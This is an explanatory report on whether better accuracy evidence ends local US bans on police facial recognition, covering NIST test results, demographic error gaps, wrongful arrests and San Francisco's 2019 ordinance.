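# Does better accuracy evidence end local bans on police facial recognition?

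## Facial recognition bans and the two kinds of objection behind them

Facial recognition software measures how alike two images of a face are. Police use it mainly to identify strangers, by comparing a picture of an unknown person with a large database of pictures of named people. American police have done this since about 2001. *A Taxonomy of Legislative Approaches to Face Recognition in the United States* (Spivack and Garvie, 2023) gives a conservative estimate that by 2016 a quarter of the country's nearly 18,000 law enforcement agencies had access to such a system. Few rules governed the practice, and defendants rarely learned that a search had led officers to them.

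In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its police from using facial recognition. About twenty other places followed by the end of 2021. Some councils said that the software too often misidentified people, especially Black people and women, while others said that police should not have the power to identify anyone who passes a camera, however well the software works. The software has since become far more accurate. That improvement should have ended or at least weakened the bans by now if errors were the real reason for them, but it should have changed little if the reason was the power itself.

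### How a police search works

A search starts with a picture of the unknown person, called the probe image, such as a still from a shop's security camera, a frame from a victim's phone or a photograph from social media. The software converts the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents it. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2024), a federal fact-finding body, explains that developers train the software on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, adjusting it until the two templates of the same person are close together and the third is far from them.

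The software then compares the probe's template with the template of every photograph in a database. Often the database holds a county's booking photographs, but it can be much larger. Thirty-one states let police search driver's license photographs, which by Spivack and Garvie's count makes more than half of American adults searchable. The company Clearview AI sells searches of a collection that by 2021 held more than 10 billion images, which it says it copied from Facebook, YouTube and other sites.

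Every comparison produces a similarity score, and two settings determine which results an officer sees. NPL (2025), Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes them as the number of top matches to return and the match threshold, the score below which the software reports no match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes the software to miss more people. The right threshold depends on what happens after the software reports a match or no match. In the Commission's example, a phone needs a high threshold because its owner can always type a password, while airport security can use a low one because an agent checks the result against other information.

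A search returns a candidate list of the database faces that most resemble the probe, ranked by score. According to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), many systems list only candidates whose scores clear the threshold. A human examiner then decides whether any of the faces belongs to the person in the probe. Police policies commonly treat the examiner's choice as an investigative lead, a reason to look for other evidence. In an interim policy of December 2023, the US Department of Justice forbade its staff to make an arrest based on a search result alone.

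Practice can fall short of that. Reviewers tend to favor a machine's suggestion, a habit called automation bias. In 2015 police in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a fifty-dollar sale of crack cocaine. A search of the county's booking photographs had returned him and four other people, and Spivack and Garvie write that nothing else tied him to the sale. His lawyer received no list of the other four. Lynch, who maintains his innocence, got eight years in prison. The Commission found no data on how often police searches are accurate.

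All of this describes a retrospective search, which police run after the event on a still image. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who passes, and the software compares each face in real time with a watchlist of people police want to find, alerting officers when a face resembles one on the list. Tracol (2025), a legal officer at the EU agency Eurojust, observes in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* that critics have aimed mostly at live systems, which amount to a constant identity check on the public. But retrospective searches also let police return to footage of a protest years later and name the people in it. In January 2025, Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, knew of no documented case of US police scanning crowds. Later that year, a newspaper investigation revealed such a program in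 New Orleans.

### What a ban forbids, and who can impose one

A thorough ban stops police from buying facial recognition software, using it, and using results from somebody else's software. Oakland's 2019 ordinance, for example, bars the city from "acquiring, obtaining, retaining, requesting, or accessing" the technology. "Requesting" matters because of borrowed searches, in which one police force asks another agency to run a search for it. Many local departments never owned a system and turn to state agencies instead, so a ban on only buying and using the software would barely affect them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, therefore urges cities to cover information from outside as well.

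The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 local bans, and officials in six cities acknowledged that police could still receive results from other agencies or businesses. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh councilman, voted for his city's ban under protest and told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." In Northampton, Massachusetts, the police chief thought her officers could accept outside results, but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) read the same ordinance and found no such exception.

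The bans vary in scope in other ways too. Madison, Wisconsin, lets police use the technology to find trafficking victims and missing children. Minneapolis has a process for city agencies to request exemptions. Portland, Oregon, went further than the rest by also covering private businesses that are open to the public. Several local surveillance ordinances let residents sue over violations, and three let courts throw out evidence, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a study by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

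A ban in the strict sense has no end date. A moratorium is a pause, and Spivack and Garvie distinguish two kinds. One runs for a fixed time, like the one Springfield, Massachusetts, adopted in 2020 to last until 2025. The other lasts until officials take a further step, such as hearing from a task force or passing a law that sets conditions for use. Some narrower prohibitions have a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless lawmakers renew them. Regulatory laws are milder and permit searches under conditions such as a warrant or a rule that prosecutors must tell the defendant about the search.

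City councils have passed most bans, but others can act:

- **Voters.** Portland, Maine, tightened its council's ban at the polls in November 2020. Tracol puts the payment due to a person whom police scan unlawfully at a minimum of $1,000 per violation.
- **States.** Vermont in October 2020 became the first to bar police use statewide, until its legislature decides otherwise. It later made an exception for investigations of sexual exploitation of children.
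- **Police chiefs.** Milwaukee's chief banned the technology by internal directive in 2026.
- **Courts.** Their limits have so far been narrower than a ban. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that defendants must learn when police used facial recognition, and a legal settlement now binds Detroit's police.

Who imposed a ban affects how easily it can end. A council has to vote in public to repeal an ordinance, but a police chief can withdraw a directive without a council vote.

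### How many bans there are

In the latest count, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, found 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically about facial recognition as of December 2025 (*Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology*, 2025). Some of these laws only attach conditions, so at most 23 local jurisdictions had legislated bans.

Counts of bans alone are slightly lower or less precise. The ACLU of Maryland said in August 2024 that more than twenty jurisdictions, including Vermont, had bans. Tracol lists sixteen local bans and moratoria and says that all remain in force. EFF lists 17 but calls its list incomplete, and it still includes New Orleans, which loosened its ban in 2022. A fair estimate is about twenty local bans, excluding Milwaukee, where the ban is a police chief's directive rather than a law.

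The timing of the bans is clearer than their total number. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reports that roughly 18 cities had bans by the end of 2020, five more adopted them in 2021, and no others did in 2022 or 2023.

### Efficacy disputes and legitimacy objections

The objections behind these bans fall into two kinds, depending on whether a perfect system would resolve them. Such a system would never name the wrong person or miss the right one, would work equally well for every race, sex and age, and would help police as often as its sellers promise. Objections it would resolve are efficacy disputes, or disagreements about whether the tool works, while those that would remain are legitimacy objections.

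Disputes about whether facial recognition works usually focus on accuracy, with less attention to usefulness. Tracol reports that Austrian police had used their software 581 times and identified 83 suspects, about one for every seven searches. People can disagree about whether that is a good result, but more evidence would help to settle the question.

Better accuracy evidence does not answer people who object to the power itself. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) states EFF's position that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". The National Academies warn that authorities could combine matches over time into a dossier of a person's activities and associations. More accurate matches would make that dossier more reliable. The city council of Jackson, Mississippi, complained in 2020 that officers abuse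 confidential databases to spy on former partners, neighbors and journalists. Greater accuracy would make such spying easier. It also would not mean that the millions of drivers whose license photographs police can search had consented.

The objection to secrecy in court is harder to classify. Defense lawyers want to know about a search partly because it may have gone wrong. A perfect system would remove that motive, but they would still have a claim to know how the state found their client.

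A perfect system has to work without error from the camera to the arrest, which is a much stricter standard than having an accurate algorithm. The best algorithms can match a probe image with more than 99 percent accuracy when both eyes are detectable, according to the National Academies, though poor lighting or an outdated reference photograph makes results worse. Laboratory tests of algorithms leave out the examiner and the detective, and experts told the Commission that such tests alone cannot account for the whole system. A council can therefore accept an excellent test score and still doubt, on efficacy grounds, that police searches are safe.

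Racial error gaps can support either kind of objection, which makes the word "bias" in an ordinance hard to interpret. Treated as a measurement, a gap is a problem of efficacy. Federal testers reported in 2019 that most algorithms produced more false matches for Black and East Asian people than for white people, but that the gap shrank or vanished in some of the best. If a department bought one of those, this part of the objection would weaken.

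Even a perfectly accurate system would reproduce imbalances in whom police search for and whose photographs they keep. Spivack and Garvie report that San Diego police used facial recognition and license plate readers on people of color up to 2.5 times as often as their share of the population would predict. Police databases also hold a disproportionate number of photographs from the same communities.

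The two problems also interact. Suppose a system's false match rate is one in a thousand for everybody. If police run searches on one group two and a half times as often per capita, that group still receives two and a half times as many false matches per capita. As long as search rates differ, the harm from false matches stays unequal unless the error rate is zero.

Past errors also leave distrust, and better software does not undo those errors. US legal records show at least seven wrongful arrests after police used the technology, six of them of Black people, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. At a Milwaukee hearing in 2026, a speaker named Johnson complained of high false positive rates for women and people of color but said the issue was less "functionality" than bias, due process and public trust, KFIZ reported in *Police in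 Wisconsin want to use facial recognition technology but face pushback*.

### Two hypotheses and four questions

Tracol states the accuracy hypothesis most directly. In his view, the US city bans rest on the software's flaws, and lawmakers may lift them once its accuracy becomes "socially acceptable". If he is right, bans should end after good test results, and the officials who end them should cite those results. Lawmakers in Washington State tried to write such a condition into law in 2019, but their bill failed. It would have paused government use and required the attorney general to certify, based on independent testing, that the tools had no accuracy or bias problems.

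The ordinances that Tracol quotes only partly fit his reading. Oakland's council warned that misidentification could lead to false incarceration. But Portland, Oregon, cited privacy, intrusiveness and a lack of transparency, and King County, Washington, cited both the threat to privacy and the technology's history of bias. When a ban rests on both kinds of objection, a good test result removes only some of its support.

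The rival hypothesis is that bans depend on legitimacy, meaning questions of consent, secrecy and trust. Canyu Gao, a researcher at Rutgers University, argues in the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) that public legitimacy "plays a decisive role" when governments restrict police technology. If so, bans should persist while accuracy improves, return after repeal, or end for reasons unrelated to testing, such as crime or a change in local politics. Officials might even ban a tool that they believe works. Milwaukee's police did so, and their statement in WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026) called facial recognition useful and public trust "far more valuable".

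Gao's article is a short commentary, and one of its examples supports the view that evidence can change policy. Chicago dropped a program that scored people's risk of involvement in violence after evaluators found little sign that it reduced crime. But poor results ended that program, while the accuracy hypothesis requires that good results lead a city council to end a ban.

Timing alone cannot show which kind of objection was behind the bans. New bans largely stopped after 2021 while the software was improving, which fits the view that accuracy was the main concern. But *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*, a July 2022 Biometric Update article, attributes reversals in that period to "pro-surveillance forces". A ban's survival also proves little, because the council may never have looked at the evidence again.

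Each case study therefore has to cover the grounds officials recorded when they imposed the ban, the evidence that emerged later, what officials cited when they ended, kept or renewed the ban, and what then happened in practice.

The recorded grounds for a ban show which objections a test result would have had to overcome. Whether better results later appeared also matters, because a council cannot respond to results that do not exist. The reasons officials cite may be pretexts, but an official who lifts a ban without mentioning accuracy gives no support to the hypothesis that better accuracy evidence ends bans. Sometimes a ban simply expires, leaving no decision to examine. California's prohibition on facial recognition with police body cameras expired in January 2023, and two years later legislators had neither renewed nor replaced it.

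Police do not always stop using facial recognition when the law tells them to, so their practice has to be examined separately from the law. In April 2026, Stanley (2026) reported in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that live scanning was still going on in the city despite a claim that it had paused. Where searches continue under a ban, the ban's survival is weak evidence that anyone's objection prevailed.

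## How accurate police facial recognition was in 2019 and is now

When San Francisco banned police facial recognition in May 2019, evidence on the software's overall accuracy was favorable, but the city's supervisors had no official measurement of whether searches falsely matched some groups more often than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests the software, published the first report on that question in December.

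### The evidence when the first bans passed

In November 2018 NIST reported on tests with more than 30 million photographs of 14.4 million people and wrote that accuracy had "improved massively" in two decades. The best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2 percent of searches, compared with 4 percent in 2014.

Those figures count a search as a success if the right person came first on the list, however low the score. But in September 2019, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* found that for at least 5 percent of images, the correct match scored too low to distinguish from false ones, so a human had to decide.

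The best-known evidence on race and sex came from a different kind of test, of products that guess whether a face is male or female. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, graded each person's skin tone, and ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products got the sex wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

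These products sorted each face into one of two classes. They did not compare faces to identify anyone, so the 34.7 percent is not the rate at which a police search names the wrong Black woman. But the study gave a reason to suspect that searches might have a similar problem. Leslie (2020) explains in *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* that nearly all large collections of faces had too many white men and too few women and people of color, and that software trained on such collections is less accurate for the underrepresented groups.

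For its December 2019 report, NIST tested identification directly, using 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, as a passport gate does, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. In the test closest to police work, which used 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false matches were more common for African American women. But NIST (2019) added that some search algorithms did not show this pattern and that "those that are the most equitable also rank among the most accurate".

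Both sides could therefore cite the same report. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* pointed to six suppliers whose search algorithms had no detectable demographic gap in false matches. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, went further in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), arguing that the data refuted the charge of bias. The critics were right about most of the algorithms, but not about the best ones. Since a police department usually runs a single algorithm, a city could not tell from either generalization how its own system would perform.

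### How NIST scores a search

Developers send NIST their software in compiled form, so the agency can run it without seeing how it works. NIST assembles a database of photographs and runs two sets of searches against it. The first set uses different photographs of people who are in the database, and the hit rate is the share of these searches that find the right person. The second set uses photographs of people who are not in the database, and the false match rate is the share of these searches that report a match anyway.

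NIST scores hits in two ways. The first counts how often the right person comes first or near the top of the candidate list, regardless of score. NIST recommends this measure for investigations after a crime, where a person reviews the candidates. The second also requires the right person to score above a fixed threshold, which suits uses such as aircraft boarding, where false matches must be rare and staff seldom step in. An algorithm can do very well on the first measure even if many of its correct answers have weak scores.

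Similarity scores are also easy to misread. Each developer chooses its own scale, and NIST warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* that a score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person.

### The newest results

Recent results on mugshots leave little room for improvement. In February 2023 an algorithm from the French company Idemia matched 99.88 percent of faces correctly in NIST's test with a database of 12 million, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In July 2024 the trade publication ID Tech reported in *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC found 99.85 percent of the people it should have found, with a threshold set to limit false matches.

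In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in the latest NIST search results. According to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the company placed first in every mugshot test, including the one with 12 million identities, and cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40 percent compared with its 2025 entry. These are the vendor's own claims, although NIST ran the tests.

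On clear mugshots, the best hit rate has hardly moved since 2018 because it was already close to 100 percent. The larger gains have come on harder photographs and in the strength of the scores. Patrick Grother, a NIST scientist, demonstrated this with his own face in his June talk *Face Recognition* (2026). He put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with pictures from other years. Algorithms from about 2023 ranked him first even when he wore sunglasses or had turned his head 60 degrees. In the 2026 version of the exercise, algorithms also found him from a full profile. These results illustrate the progress, but they can't measure it because they come from one man's face.

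Grother states that a search "will succeed 100% of the time" if it uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the older photograph is not too old, and the image is unmanipulated and has only limited quality problems. Even then, he makes exceptions for twins, covered faces and differences between demographic groups.

Accuracy also varies with age. An algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in February 2024 missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men when it had to recognize them ten years after a photograph from their early teens. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60, and some other algorithms did much better with teenagers. The accuracy figures for mugshots may therefore not hold when police search old juvenile photographs.

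### Which demographic gaps closed

Gaps between demographic groups in missed matches matter much less than they did, at least for good photographs. If an algorithm misses 0.15 percent of people overall, a group with five times that miss rate would still be matched more than 99 percent of the time. The remaining gaps often come from how the photographs are taken. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people.

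Gaps in false matches between groups appear even in excellent photographs. NIST explains that an algorithm may give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group, for instance because its training data included too few people from that group. A single threshold then lets through more false matches for that group.

NIST's current test of these gaps in searches, last described in December 2025, uses a database of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of 349,746 adults. The searches use 858,098 clearer pictures of the kind people submit for visas. NIST has no ethnicity records for these people, so it sorts them by sex and four regions of birth. In one example, the false match rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women was about 19 times that for East European women. Elsewhere in the table,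 a rate was no more than three times as high.

These differences can also be large in absolute terms. Grother gives results at a threshold that produces a false match in about one of every 500 searches for East European women. At that threshold, one algorithm produced a false match in one of every 16 searches for East Asian women.

The contents of the database also affect these rates, which is why NIST warns against carrying them over to other databases. Suppose that a single comparison between two strangers has a probability p of producing a false match. In a database of N people, the probability that a search produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when that product is small. Grother works through a case with two groups, in which people falsely match only members of their own group:

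| | Photographs in the database | False matches per comparison | False match rate per search | False matches in 1,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 20% | about 200 |
| Group B | 80,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 0.8% | about 8 |

Group A makes up a fifth of the database but has 25 times as many false matches. If police added another 20,000 photographs of its members, its false match rate would nearly double with no change to the software. The overrepresentation of Black people in police databases causes extra false matches in the same way.

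The same arithmetic applies to NIST's own examples. Its database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so the larger group had more than three times as many chances of a false match. That explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap. The database held just 10,675 West African women. If most false matches occur within a group, their 19-fold gap per search implies a gap of about 50-fold per comparison. The gap per search would have been larger in a database with more West African women.

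As in 2019, a department can therefore buy an algorithm with small gaps in false matches between demographic groups or one with very large gaps. The current search tables sort people by region of birth, so they don't directly measure results for African Americans, the group at the center of the American debate, as the 2019 mugshot test did. Grother advises agencies to raise the threshold, monitor false matches in their own operations and avoid algorithms with wide gaps.

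### Photographs of the kind police have

Police often search with frames from security cameras, which can be dark, blurred or taken from above. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) tested how such defects affect the errors facial recognition makes. They used computer-generated faces so they could degrade the same picture by exact amounts and change the angle of thousands of heads at little cost.

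The researchers generated 50,000 faces and used another program to label each one by race, sex and age. After removing children and unusable images, they drew a database of 167 faces that roughly matched the racial makeup of the US population. They then used ArcFace, a strong open-source recognition model, to search for 167 faces, 83 of which were in the database. A fixed threshold determined how many candidates the software returned. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution one at a time, and repeated the whole process 256 times with new samples.

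Misses rose as the pictures got worse, most sharply with blur and low resolution. False matches were usually most common when the images were close to their original high quality. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that damage to an image lowers the scores of strangers as well as those of true matches. However, low contrast and excessive brightness could also produce many false matches. Even so, the highest false match rate was about one-twentieth of the highest miss rate.

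Race and sex affected the rates of both false matches and misses. Black people, especially Black women, tended to have the most false matches, and white men often had the fewest, though this gap narrowed as image quality fell. Asian and Black women generally had higher miss rates, and those differences widened as image quality fell. The results are mainly shown as curves, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their exact size.

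The experiment gives reason not to judge police systems by their mugshot scores, but its rates would not transfer to a real search. A database of 12 million has about 72,000 times as many chances of a false match as one of 167. Only about 5 percent of the generated faces were Black, and the researchers had to assume the labels were correct. Real footage also tends to combine several defects, while the experiment varied one at a time.

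Cuellar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that facial recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even on the worst images and for the groups for which it is least accurate. They list a false positive rate of 0.0001 percent and a miss rate of 0.06 percent for facial recognition, against 0.1 and 7.5 percent for fingerprint comparison. But the facial recognition figures come from NIST tests in which software compared pairs of good photographs, so they do not show how the technology compares with fingerprints when software searches a database of millions of people for a match to a blurred frame.

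Evidence from NIST also complicates the finding that poor images produce fewer false matches. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel picture receiving a high similarity score against a larger picture of a different person, and reports that false matches increase as a head turns away from the camera. The two sets of results used different software and different kinds of image damage, so each may be correct for the conditions it tested. A department cannot infer from either one how its product performs on its own footage.

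Officers sometimes edit a poor image before searching, and no standard test covers this practice. Cuellar and colleagues cite an officer who copied facial features from sharper pictures and pasted them onto a suspect's photograph, so the software searched for a composite face that belonged to no real person.

### A live example: 10,000 faces

The number of errors that affect the public also depends on how police use the software. In a hypothetical case, a live system scans 10,000 people on a shopping street, five of whom are on the watchlist. The system has a hit rate of 90 percent and raises one false alert for every 6,000 faces.

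On average, the system will correctly flag 4.5 of the five people on the list and produce about 1.7 false alerts from the other 9,995 faces. Almost everyone will walk past without an alert, but about one in four of the roughly six alerts officers receive will point to the wrong person.

If only one person on the watchlist walks by, the system will still raise about 1.7 false alerts but only 0.9 correct ones, so about two-thirds of the alerts will be wrong. The software is equally accurate in both cases. A police force that reports only the false alert rate per face leaves out how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist, which affects how far officers can trust an alert.

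The length of the watchlist also matters. Grother describes a casino looking for 500 known cheats with software that falsely matches one in a million pairs of strangers. Each visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of triggering a false alert, so 10,000 visitors a day would trigger about five. With most algorithms, a list ten times as long would produce about ten times as many false alerts, unless the casino raised the threshold and accepted more misses. Some algorithms keep the rate roughly constant as the list grows.

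### A retrospective example: 100 searches

Retrospective searches can produce wrong candidates far more often because the suspect's photograph may not be in the database, a problem that has little to do with accuracy. Suppose detectives run 100 searches, the suspect's photograph is in the database in 60 of them, and the software always returns a candidate list. With a hit rate of 98 percent, the accuracy level that Virginia later wrote into law, about 59 lists would include the suspect and about 41 would contain only other people.

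The suspect is in the database in 60 of the 100 searches. The software will list the suspect in 58.8 of those and miss the suspect in 1.2. In the other 40 searches, the suspect is not in the database, but the software still returns the closest faces it finds. Every candidate will therefore be wrong in about 41 searches.

Better software would barely change the total. A hit rate of 90 percent would leave 46 such lists, and a perfect hit rate would leave 40. Grother says that a system that always returns candidates has a false alarm rate of 100 percent for people who are not in the database. A larger database would include more of the suspects but would also be more likely to contain strangers who closely resemble the suspects who are still missing from it.

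A match threshold can reduce the problem, but users can sometimes lower it. In Grother's illustration of Clearview AI's system, a search at a threshold of 45 returns no candidates, but the same search at 42 returns two leads.

The examiner is supposed to reject the wrong faces, but people often make mistakes. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a 2015 study by David White and colleagues that Grother draws on, tested people on candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. They made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

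According to Grother, algorithms are now far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the person is tired, hurried or untrained. People may still be better at ruling someone out, for example by noticing a small mark that appears in only one of the pictures. Examiners need that skill for the 41 lists that don't include the right person. If they picked a face from one in ten of those lists, detectives would end up with about four innocent suspects from the 100 searches.

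### At least fifteen wrongful arrests

At least fifteen wrongful arrests linked to police facial recognition have been documented in the United States. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* (Yu and Wessler, spring 2026) names fourteen people, including Robert Williams, whose arrest led to new rules in Detroit. It omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was arrested for check fraud in 2024 after a match by police in Florence, Kentucky. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge allowed his lawsuit to continue and held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

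Other totals differ because compilers count cases differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine cases as of March 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls Robert Dillon's case the fifteenth, although it is already among Yu and Wessler's fourteen. The AI Incident Database includes Francisco Arteaga, who spent four years in detention in New Jersey after a 2019 match and whose appeal led to the state's disclosure ruling. Adding his case would bring the total to sixteen.

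Six of the fifteen arrests took place in 2024 or 2025, compared with three in 2019 and 2020, so better software has not visibly reduced them. The count cannot show whether an individual search has become safer, because nobody knows how many searches police ran in each period. It is also certainly incomplete, since defendants often never learn of a search and cases can take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but her case was added to the list only in 2026.

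Williams's case began when a bank investigator sent an image of a fraud suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a search and replied with Williams's name. Maryland detectives compared the photographs themselves, thought the two women looked alike and obtained warrants without checking whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, had been in Maryland. She spent six months in jail. The detectives could not have applied any published accuracy score to this search because they did not know who had run it or how.

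In at least seven cases, according to Yu and Wessler, police put the software's candidate into a photo lineup. The software had chosen that face for its resemblance to the suspect, so it looked more like him than the other faces did. When the witness picked it, police treated the choice as independent confirmation. Police made other arrests despite obvious differences from the suspect. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, and New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man they wanted.

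Dillon's case shows that a vendor's high ranking does not guarantee a correct match. A Florida sheriff's office reported a "93 percent match" between Dillon and a man in surveillance footage, but Dillon was not that man. The office's system runs Idemia algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. Idemia leads NIST's mugshot tests, but Grother warns that agencies may still be using old versions of an algorithm. The 93 percent was also a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man in the footage.

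### How often searches solve crimes

To judge whether the tool works, police need to know its accuracy and how often searches lead to a correct identification, an arrest or a solved case. Few figures are available, but Miami police ran 2,500 searches from 2020 to 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to the AI Incident Database, which draws on a Washington Post investigation. That is about seven arrests and two convictions for every 100 searches. The authorities told fewer than 7 percent of the defendants that they had used the software.

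These numbers do not measure how much the searches helped. Some of the arrests might have happened anyway, and some convictions may have come after the count ended. Austria's figure of one identification for every seven searches is not comparable, because an identification need not lead to an arrest. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar cases in which police did and did not run a search.

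The dispute over how well police facial recognition works has narrowed since 2019 but has not ended. Opponents can no longer reasonably deny that good algorithms can find a person among millions from a clear photograph, or that a buyer can choose one with small differences in accuracy between demographic groups. But usually nobody has measured how well a local police department's own system handles poor footage, how often its examiners choose the wrong face, or how many crimes its searches solve.

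## San Francisco: a ban that has stood since 2019

San Francisco's ban grew out of an error by a license plate reader, not a facial recognition system. In 2009 a police plate reader misread the plate of Denise Green, an off-duty driver for the city's transit system, and flagged her Lexus as stolen. Officers did not check the number themselves. Six of them surrounded her, forced her to her knees and held her at gunpoint, and the city later paid $500,000 to settle her lawsuits. The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* traces the 2019 law to this case but dates the stop to 2014. Mission Local (2024), a local news site, dates it to 2009.

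After the Green case, in which police forced a San Franciscan to her knees because of a misread plate, the city restricted plate readers but kept using them. It banned facial recognition outright. If errors had been the main concern, plate readers would have been the more obvious technology to ban. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials had come to see the misread plate as one part of a wider potential for abuse.

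In November 2018 voters approved Proposition B, a "Privacy First Policy" proposed by Supervisor Aaron Peskin. Peskin then sponsored the Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance to put it into effect. On May 14, 2019, the Board of Supervisors, the city's eleven-member council, backed the ordinance by 8 votes to 1, with two of the ordinance's sponsors absent. After amendments, the board gave it final approval on June 4 by 10 votes to 1. Mayor London Breed let it become law without her signature.

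Most of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) deals with surveillance tools other than facial recognition, and for these, evidence that a tool works counts for a great deal. A department that wants such a tool must describe how well it has worked elsewhere and what harm it might do. The board may approve it only if the benefits outweigh the costs and civil liberties are protected. The department must then report every year on whether the tool is effective.

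The ordinance makes it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or information obtained from it, whatever the rest of the chapter allows. Departments have no approval process in which to present test results, however good. The ban also has no end date and does not provide for a review if the software improves.

### The recorded grounds

The ordinance opens with seven findings, lettered (a) to (g). Only (d) is specifically about facial recognition, and it makes three separate claims. The table sorts them all by whether a perfect system would resolve the objection.

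| Finding | What the board found | Would a perfect system resolve it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a), (e) | The public should debate surveillance early and have real influence on decisions | No |
| (b) | Decisions should give strong weight to civil rights and liberties | Partly, because wrongful arrests would stop |
| (c) | Surveillance has served to intimidate and oppress some groups more than others | No |
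| (d), first claim | The danger to civil rights outweighs the technology's "purported benefits" | Partly, because the benefits would be real |
| (d), second claim | The technology will worsen racial injustice | Partly, because error gaps would close but unequal use would remain |
| (d), third claim | It threatens people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring | No |
| (f), (g) | Enforceable safeguards and reporting must accompany any surveillance tool | No |

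None of the ordinance's findings mentions accuracy or misidentification. They touch on efficacy only indirectly, by calling the technology's benefits "purported" and by citing racial injustice, some of which may come from the software's mistakes. The claim about continuous monitoring is the clearest objection to the technology's legitimacy, because better software would make such monitoring easier.

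Peskin's fact sheet, *Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance & Facial Recognition Ban*, justified the ban by citing growing concern about surveillance and research showing that the software was prone to misidentify women and people of color. The misidentification argument helped promote the ordinance but does not appear in its findings.

### "Not ready for prime time"

Peskin made both kinds of argument. He described identifying people with software and cameras as "not ready for prime time", the news agency AFP reported in *San Francisco bans facial recognition use by police and govt* (2019). The phrase suggests that the technology might be ready one day. But he also said that the city could have "security without being a security state", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, and accuracy tests don't address that concern.

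The groups that campaigned for the ordinance were more consistent. EFF objected that the software misidentified women and people of color more often, but added that "even if those failures were addressed", the government could soon track people in real time at worship, at protests and with their partners. AFP reported that the ACLU considered general surveillance of people under no suspicion the biggest danger. In the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, the coalition behind the law called the technology "incompatible with a healthy democracy".

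The accuracy argument came mostly from people who opposed a permanent ban. Joel Engardio was vice president of Stop Crime SF, a residents' group that thought the software could help find missing children and people with dementia. According to Security Sales & Integration's *San Francisco Becomes First U.S. City to Ban Facial Recognition Software*, he agreed that the failure rate was too high but wanted the city to stop using the software for the time being and "keep the door open for when the technology improves." This would have been a moratorium conditional on accuracy, as the accuracy hypothesis predicts, but the board chose a ban without conditions.

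Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF proposed safeguards and oversight instead of a ban. His argument did not depend on the software improving.

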